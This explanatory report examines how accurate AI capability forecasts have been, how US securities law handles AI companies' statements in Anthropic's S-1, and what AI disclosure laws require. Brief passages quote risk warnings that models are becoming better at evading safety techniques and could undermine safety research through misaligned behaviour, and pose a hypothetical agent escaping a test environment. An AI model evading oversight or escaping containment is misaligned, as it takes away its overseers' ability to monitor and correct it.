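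The group also ran three versions of its full model, which used time horizons, uplift and revenue respectively to set the level of effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The versions gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement deserves only a little weight, because the versions share most of their structure and the same people chose the inputs. The group admits that it may have unconsciously picked values that fitted its existing views.

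### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions with known answers so far.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening when it did, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. All four questions concern the same underlying development, so the errors are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones.

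A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

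Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was a good deal more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely, which simple rules predict well. Even so, anyone offering an elaborate forecast of AI progress should have to show that it is more accurate than extending the current trend.

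### Expert panels

FRI now also surveys a standing panel of experts. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts answered questions about AI in science, according to *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

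On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A 60% chance spread evenly over the years to 2040 implies only about a 5% chance in the first 14 months. The forecast still has a good Brier score of 0.16, because the experts thought the event more likely than not and it happened. Scoring a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can therefore miss a large error about timing.

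A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The wording of a question can also distort the results. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after critics spotted a problem, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, not how likely each outcome was. For example, an expert could expect 30% of colleagues to describe progress as rapid without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance.

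Results also depend on who answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 accepted. They found some of the researchers by searching for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion". Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but a sample like this can't show how common that view is among researchers generally.

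Most of the 25 interviewees expected AI to master coding before research. They disagreed about when this would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which should make them better informed, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress. Readers can't tell from the interviews how much each influences their views.

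### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop that includes numerical predictions. They have since graded it publicly, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

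The clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that participants in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

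| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold for AI by July 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
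| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | April 2025 | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on choices made after the forecast. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the group's model actually implied, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. In August the group raised its overall estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. By then it had dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so this estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

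Kokotajlo and Lifland have also revised their forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They now use the term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both forecasters' dates about a year and a half earlier.

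| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts has shrunk from 31 years to about four, mostly because Lifland revised his. Since 2024, both have moved their forecasts earlier at some times and later at others, as honest forecasters should when the evidence is noisy. In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because a few months of news can shift a forecast by more than a year, plans shouldn't rely on the date alone.

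Several newspapers overstated the January revision by comparing two different statistics. In the earlier forecast, 2027 was the most likely year, while the later figure of about 2030 was a median. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of the next two years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. A reporter who compared those two dates could wrongly write that the forecaster had backed down, even though both come from the same forecast.

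Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies slow development, a missed date will no longer be clear evidence that a forecast was wrong.

### A jump in mathematics

The fastest recent change came in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and counted 32 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record was four in a year. Extrapolating even that record rate would have predicted two in six months, a sixteenth of the actual number. Trend extrapolation beat the individual forecasters in FRI's tournament, but it fails badly when the trend changes abruptly.

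The hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October also surprised many mathematicians. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected responses from the field. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the theorems was "complete science fiction".

The count of 32 covers famous problems, which attract the most effort from AI companies and mathematicians, so it doesn't mean that AI can now solve a third of all open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, or 9%, and that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had warned in August that counting solutions to well-known problems is a crude measure of progress in mathematics.

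These results also show that a single speed can't fully describe AI progress, since a forecast could have been right about the average and badly wrong about both coding and mathematics. Coding scores in 2025 were lower than *AI 2027* predicted, and a year later AI improved at mathematics faster than almost anyone had expected.

### Why revenue forecasts are easier to settle

*Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported on 1 June 2026 that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. The company later reported $11.6 billion, about 6% more.

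This was a weak test of Anthropic's forecasting because two of the quarter's three months were already over. If sales grew steadily from the first quarter to the second, June sales were about $5 billion. If Anthropic knew its April and May sales exactly, the whole error was in its June estimate, which was about 15% too low.

Longer-range revenue forecasts have missed by more, in both directions. The 2025 survey underestimated revenue twofold, and *AI 2027* was also too low. It forecast that the leading company would reach $55 billion of annualised revenue in 2026, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. By contrast, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and found that the essay's forecast of an AI revenue run rate of about $100 billion was behind schedule in June. Fiegerman also mentions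 a report that OpenAI had missed some internal revenue targets, although its finance chief said that the company was meeting its objectives.

Revenue forecasts are not much more accurate than capability forecasts, but they are much easier to check. Accounting rules define revenue before anyone makes the forecast, the quarter ends on a known date, and a listed company has to publish the result.

There is often no agreed test for whether a capability forecast has come true. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", which it described as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would arrive by early 2027. Checking that prediction requires deciding which disciplines count and what it means to match a prizewinner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. It estimates the chance at about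 6%, using a more precise definition that it had to write first. Anthropic could still declare success in 2027 under a looser definition, because none was agreed in advance.

Forecasters can give a question about AGI a clear answer by naming a judge, but the forecast is then about the judge's opinion. In FRI's tournament, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%.

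A forecast also needs a probability. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each prediction, readers can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be impressive if most of the predictions had been long shots and poor if most had been near certainties.

### Why experts read the same data differently

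More data would not settle every dispute. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss AI that does AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants kept talking past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

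| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each advance speeds up the next, and obstacles soon give way |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but advances get harder to find and abilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do hold back the rest |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

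Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go at most 5 times faster, because people would still need the same time for the remaining 20%.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate fits all four pictures, and two people who agreed on every figure in Anthropic's records could still make opposite forecasts. Someone who expects an explosion will point to the rise and predict that AI will soon lead most of the work. Someone who thinks in terms of Amdahl's law will point to the other 74%, because research would go only 1.35 times faster if the 26% stood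 for working time and Claude did that work instantly.

Toner and colleagues found that each camp can also explain away evidence against its view. When they met, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed clumsy software tools and thought the problem would soon disappear. Similarly, fast progress on coding might lead to fast progress on everything else, or coding might just be unusually easy to specify and check.

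Tracking which kinds of research work AI can do would separate these views better than tracking the rising share of work that is automated. Toner and colleagues suggest following AI's progress from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting the direction of research. The time AI takes to reach each stage gives some indication of when it will reach the last. If a company's researchers keep moving into new kinds of work that AI can't do, that supports the expanding pie view. But evidence about the final stages may arrive only shortly before full automation, too late to be much use as a warning.

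### Can regulators use uncertain forecasts?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that regulators should ignore forecasts of AI capability. The best-known forecasters moved a central estimate by more than a year in three months, experts had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold below 10%, and people with the same data reach opposite conclusions. A law written for a milestone expected in 2028 could be obsolete before it takes effect, or could restrict companies to prevent a danger that never arises.

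The objection is strong against rules that depend on one date but weaker against preparation, because a regulator can decide whether to prepare by knowing only whether the risk is above a certain level. Suppose that preparing for a dangerous capability costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the capability arrived within two years. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Two forecasters who put the probability at 15% and 60% disagree widely, but both estimates justify preparing.

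Now suppose the regulator is considering a halt to some training runs, which would cost $10 billion and prevent the same damage. The threshold rises to 50%, and the two forecasters are on opposite sides of it. Uncertainty therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones, such as hiring technical staff or agreeing in advance who should receive a warning.

A government that needs two years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to receive companies' data won't be ready until two years after the proof arrives if it waits for proof before starting. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion in AI's abilities is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should begin now.

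If a forecast has a date and a probability, regulators can also score it and learn whose forecasts to trust. They could tell little about a 40% forecast from one result, but after thirty or forty such forecasts, they could easily spot a company that is always too confident.

Scoring forecasters on their accuracy works much less well for the distant risks that worry regulators most. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the scores gave no reason to favour the more worried participants. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but a much weaker reason to trust their view on whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

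## How does securities law treat facts, opinions and forecasts?

US securities law applies different standards to facts, opinions and forecasts, and the standard also depends on where and when a company makes the statement. A company that misstates last quarter's revenue in a prospectus can owe its investors billions of dollars, even if the mistake was innocent. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong usually breaks no US law.

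### When must a company publish its accounts?

A US company that has not sold shares to the public or listed them on an exchange must still report to the SEC if it has enough shareholders. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires this of a company with more than $10 million in assets once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions and individuals the SEC considers able to protect their own interests, mostly because they are wealthy.

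Every large AI developer has more than $10 million in assets, so only the number of holders matters, and a company has a good deal of control over that. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly don't count, under a 2012 change by Congress. A fund normally counts as one holder, however many people have invested in it. Private companies also tend to restrict resales, which keeps the number of holders down.

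Suppose a developer has 6,000 employees with shares, 200 funds with 50 investors each, and 300 wealthy individual shareholders. More than 16,000 people have money in the company, but under section 12(g) it has only 500 holders, a quarter of the limit.

The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that the resulting deadline had sped up their decision to go public. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini argues that the number of shareholders is no longer a good measure of a company's influence, and proposes extra triggers such as valuation or revenue. A company that passed one would file the same annual and quarterly reports as a listed company, without having to list. Moini points out that OpenAI has 910 million weekly users, yet the public knows less about its finances than about a regional bank's.

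Cargill and Koch are also huge, and few people think the public suffers because they are private. Moini replies that businesses are coming to depend on AI models much faster than they ever depended on any comparable private company. That is a good reason to want to know whether a developer can pay its bills, and its accounts would help show this. They would be much less useful for judging whether its models are safe or reliable, and Moini doesn't claim otherwise. Revenue would be a better trigger for disclosure than valuation, because an auditor can check revenue, while the value of a private company is partly guesswork. Neither trigger would help with AI units inside larger groups such as Google, because these units' finances are already reported, but only as part of the group's.

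The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as public ones. OpenAI, which is a private company, therefore must not deceive the funds that buy its shares, but it has no general duty to tell the public anything.

### What counts as material?

Most liability for false statements depends on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders must be told before a vote, the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. SEC chairman Paul Atkins applied the same test to AI in a March 2026 speech, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

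That test is harder to apply to something that might happen than to something that already has. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer that denied three times that it was in merger talks before it announced a merger. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. Multiplying the two shows how the test works, although courts don't calculate a figure.

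Take an AI developer worth $900 billion that faces two risks in the coming year:

| Risk | Probability | Loss to shareholders | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a lawsuit | 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| A severe AI accident | 1% | $450 billion | $4.5 billion |

The accident's expected loss is 45 times the lawsuit's, even though the lawsuit is 50 times as likely. An executive who left out the accident because it "almost certainly won't happen" would be misapplying the test. But nobody can measure the accident's probability, assumed here to be 1%. If it is really 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $45 million and the lawsuit matters more.

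The test also leaves out most of the harm that an accident could do to other people. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so if the accident did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted the developer, they would still lose only $900 billion. Information can therefore matter far more to the public than to an investor, which is one reason for having separate AI laws.

A company does not have to publish everything that is material. The Supreme Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak, and confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence. The duty arises when an SEC form requires the information, or when leaving it out would make something the company has said a half-truth.

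### False statements of fact

The strictest rule applies to the S-1. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in it without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defence except to show that something else caused the buyers' losses. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, and the auditor is liable only for the figures it audited.

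If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price because a false statement in its S-1 was exposed, the buyers could claim up to about $47 billion.

Investors suing over a statement outside an offering document usually have to use Rule 10b-5, which also covers interviews and blog posts that mislead the market. They must prove that they relied on the statement, that it caused their loss, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

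### Opinions

*Omnicare* (2015) concerned a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. In its registration statement, it said it believed that its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue over an opinion in these situations:

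- The speaker didn't actually hold it.
- It contained a false fact. "We believe our model is the best because we trained it on twice as much data" is false if the company used no more data than its rivals.
- The speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and the omission misled investors. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company has looked into the question.

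The last situation is the most important for AI companies, because they know much more than outsiders about how their models perform. But the Court added that a company doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way. For example, the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a doubt about how much AI was speeding up research, which the public version left out. If the public wording had appeared in a prospectus, an investor could have sued over the omission but would probably have lost, because Anthropic still thought its estimate of the speed-up was more likely to be too high than too low.

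### Forecasts and the safe harbour

A forward-looking statement is a projection, plan or prediction. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for such statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. A company that already reports to the SEC can defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast in either of two ways:

1. It identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
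2. The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Several appeals courts have read the safe harbour as requiring only one of these conditions, so a company with good enough warnings may escape a private suit even over a forecast it didn't believe. The SEC can still bring its own case, because the safe harbour covers only private lawsuits.

The statute's protection for forecasts excludes statements made in an initial public offering and figures in the financial statements. IPOs are excluded because new companies have no record of past forecasts for investors to judge them by, and their buyers arguably need the most protection. The drawback is that companies respond by withholding forecasts. Sidley Austin's *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the SEC, reports that issuers and underwriters generally "scrub" financial forecasts from their presentations to investors.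 IPO investors therefore don't see the projections that managers use to run the company.

Forecasts in an S-1 have some protection. Under the SEC's Rule 175, a company is not liable for certain financial projections and statements of its plans if it made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Judges have developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings next to a forecast can stop it from being misleading. Sidley complains that courts apply this doctrine inconsistently.

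The safe harbour for forecasts still excluded IPOs when Anthropic's S-1 was with the SEC in the summer of 2026. Atkins had opened a consultation on IPO rules in May, with comments due by 27 July, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026). In its response, Sidley asked for IPO forecasts to have a liability standard like the safe harbour's, and for a law extending the safe harbour itself to IPOs. The investor-protection group Better Markets opposed the whole initiative, arguing in its letter *IPO Modernization* (2026) that the SEC was removing long-standing protections for investors.

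The SEC has also proposed letting many more companies use a short registration form, as Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues describe in *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*. Sidley wrote its letter two months after that proposal, so the proposal probably left the IPO exclusion alone. A November proposal would cut what companies report about executives' pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that this proposal, like many of the SEC's recent ones, is not a final rule.

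### Three sentences under these rules

The same sentence can carry different risks in a prospectus and in a call with investors a year later.

| Sentence | In the IPO prospectus | In a results call a year later |
|---|---|---|
| "Our revenue last quarter was $16.95 billion" | Liable for a material error, even an honest one | Liable if the speaker knew or was reckless |
| "We believe our model is the most capable" | Liable if insincere, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads about its basis | The same, but investors must also prove knowledge or recklessness |
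| "We expect AI to do most of our research by the end of 2027" | No statutory safe harbour; the company needs a genuine belief, a reasonable basis and specific warnings | Protected from private suits by meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false |

For the revenue figure, the main question is how large an error has to be to count as material. Accountants often start from a 5% rule of thumb, which here would be about $850 million, but the SEC's staff has warned against relying on it alone. A smaller error is more likely to be material if it turns a loss into a profit. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was $567 million, so overstating revenue by 3.4% would have been enough to hide it.

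"Our model is the most capable" is harder to classify. A court might dismiss it as puffery, a boast too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Naming a benchmark makes the claim more useful to investors but riskier for the company. "Our model has the highest score on this benchmark" is a statement of fact, and in a prospectus it would be false if a competitor had passed that score the day before, even if nobody at the company had noticed. Adding "we believe" turns it into an opinion. But if the company had run ten benchmarks and lost on seven, the opinion could still mislead, because investors would assume it reflected the company's evidence as a whole.

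The research forecast is the best protected of the three, as long as it makes no claim about the present. In "Claude already leads most of our research and will soon lead all of it", the safe harbour doesn't cover the first half, which also conflicts with Anthropic's own estimate of 26% for August. The word "soon" helps the company too, because nobody can show that an undated prediction has failed.

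The example is close to what Anthropic has told investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, the S-1 makes recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An investor who bought shares because of that plan would find it hard to sue if it failed, unless Anthropic had no reasonable basis for the plan or had concealed evidence that it wasn't working.

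### What do Anthropic's risk warnings tell an investor?

An S-1 must describe the material risks of buying the shares. Anthropic's S-1 has about 94 pages of them (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), while SpaceX's prospectus had 38 (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, and Meta's had 15,600 (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

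Risk factor sections have grown longer than the SEC planned. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalls that when he voted in 2005 to extend risk factors to annual reports, he expected two or three pages on the risks that most worried managers. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary from any company whose risk section ran past 15 pages, but many companies added the summary without shortening the section. Sidley attributes the length to fear of lawsuits. If a company leaves out a risk and it then happens, investors will call the omission misleading, whereas an unnecessary warning has almost no downside.

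A warning that lawyers would include anyway is weak evidence of what managers believe. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. But it gives no probability, so a company that put the chance of AI destroying humanity at one in a million could use the same words. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put that chance at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz complains that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

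An investor probably could not sue Anthropic for omitting a number from the S-1. Amodei's estimate was already public, so it was part of the total mix of information, and it covers AI in general. Extinction is also a strange risk for an investor to price, because it would destroy every other investment too and so gives no reason to prefer a different share. Anthropic's share price should instead reflect the risk of smaller catastrophes that would ruin the company but that its shareholders would survive.

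Anthropic's more specific warnings are more useful. It says that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. An investor can conclude that the company itself would bear much of the cost. Anthropic also warns that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It adds that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Shareholders could ask about each of these risks every quarter.

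### When a "possible" risk has already happened

A statement that something could happen suggests that it hasn't happened. Facebook warned investors that other companies might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges over that wording. In 2023 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let investors sue over similar statements, even though the misuse had not visibly harmed Facebook's business at the time. The same court had ruled in 2021 against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had found a serious privacy flaw but told investors that its risks had not materially changed.

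Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are about the future, so a reasonable investor wouldn't read them as a report on what has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit has the better argument when the company knows about the event, because investors read a warning to judge how likely an event is, and the fact that it just happened is strong evidence.

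The hardest cases for AI companies will be incidents that did no damage, which can still be material because of what they reveal about the risk of future ones. Suppose a developer warns that its agents "could" escape from a test environment, when one had escaped a month earlier and staff had stopped it within an hour at no cost. The company could argue that the incident was immaterial. But if investors had put the chance of a $20 billion escape at 1% a year, and news of the incident would have raised their estimate to 5%, the expected annual loss would rise from $200 million to $1 billion.

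Anthropic avoids this problem in at least one place in its S-1, where it states that criminals "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, and then warns of worse attacks. A developer that has had a near miss can do the same by writing that an agent has escaped once and could escape again.

SEC Chair Atkins has suggested a rule under which companies would not be liable for failing to disclose the effects of publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026), a post on the insurance and litigation blog The D&O Diary, likes the idea but points out that it lacks detail.

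A developer that caused a major AI disaster might claim the protection, because the disaster would be well publicised and would affect most companies. Sidley's version avoids this by covering only risks that are not specific to a company's business or industry. Sidley would also cap risk factors at 20 to 25 pages. Anthropic would then have to cut about three-quarters of its warnings, which might make the rest easier to find.

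### Does AI need its own disclosure rules?

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted to recommend guidance on AI. Companies would have to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report separately on its material effects on their internal operations and their customers. The committee argued that companies describe AI so inconsistently that investors can't compare them.

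Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his view that existing rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material. The D&O Diary quotes him warning against detailed requirements "for every 'new thing' that affects a business". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why disclosures should be uniform when companies use AI in different ways. She also worried that asking about board oversight would push companies to set up oversight they don't need.

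Peirce's objection is strong for most companies. A supermarket that uses AI to forecast demand and a bank that uses it to approve loans have little to compare, and a standard form could produce pages of text that nobody reads. A general rule also doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

Atkins's claim that existing rules suffice is less convincing, because companies don't have to publish all material information. The SEC's forms require companies to disclose known trends, major risks and serious cybersecurity incidents, but they have no item for a sudden jump in a model's abilities or for an AI accident that isn't a cybersecurity incident. A listed developer could lawfully wait until its next report to disclose information that would move its share price, as long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime and neither it nor its executives traded on the information.

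Materiality also doesn't make companies' disclosures comparable. Google and Anthropic can both report truthfully how much of their work AI does but use measures that no investor can reconcile. The committee's proposal wouldn't solve this if each company could choose its own definition of AI. The committee was thinking mainly of companies that use AI. A developer would need to define its tests and its measures of research, not the term "AI".

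The D&O Diary argues that the recommendation should also have covered the risks of AI, including AI that other companies use. It cites a lawsuit in which investors accuse Reddit of playing down the effect of Google's AI on its business. The suit supports both sides, because investors could bring it under the existing rules, as Atkins would expect, but did so only after losing money.

### How has the SEC enforced the rules?

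In June 2024 the SEC's staff told companies what it would look for in their statements about AI, without creating new duties. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), its criteria included whether a company described its own risks and whether it had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects.

Earlier that year, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false or misleading claims about how they used AI. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into its investment models when it had not. The cases were simple because the claims were about what the firms were already doing, which the SEC could check against the firms' own systems. Neither case tested a claim about how capable a model is or what it will do next. The combined penalty would also be tiny for a leading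 developer, since Anthropic took in that amount about every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Anthropic's S-1 had become public four days earlier, and investors were worried about circular deals and a possible bubble. Woodcock named no company or deal, but said his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information and that if companies failed to provide it, "enforcement will be present".

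It is hard to tell how seriously to take this warning. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm adds that the agency's leaders regard that year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases in priority areas.

Lawsuits by investors are probably the greater deterrent for a company that has just sold $93.5 billion of shares, but they could become rarer too. In September 2025 the SEC decided to stop blocking companies from going public if their rules send shareholders' claims to private arbitration, where investors often cannot sue as a group and the proceedings are usually confidential. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has banned such rules for federal securities claims. Atkins has publicly asked whether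 Texas, which is competing with Delaware to attract companies, will allow them.

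## What do AI laws require companies to report, and to whom?

Securities law protects people who buy shares, so it requires companies to disclose a danger to the public only if it could also cost shareholders money. Laws in California, the European Union and, from 1 January 2027, New York address these dangers directly. They require developers to explain how they test for and control catastrophic risks and to report certain accidents to the authorities, but they don't set a maximum level of risk.

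### The three laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute). The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York copies much of SB 53. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 and then negotiated amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

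The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market and adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed while Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
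|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties usually start above 10^25 operations |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where they help to assess or reduce risk |
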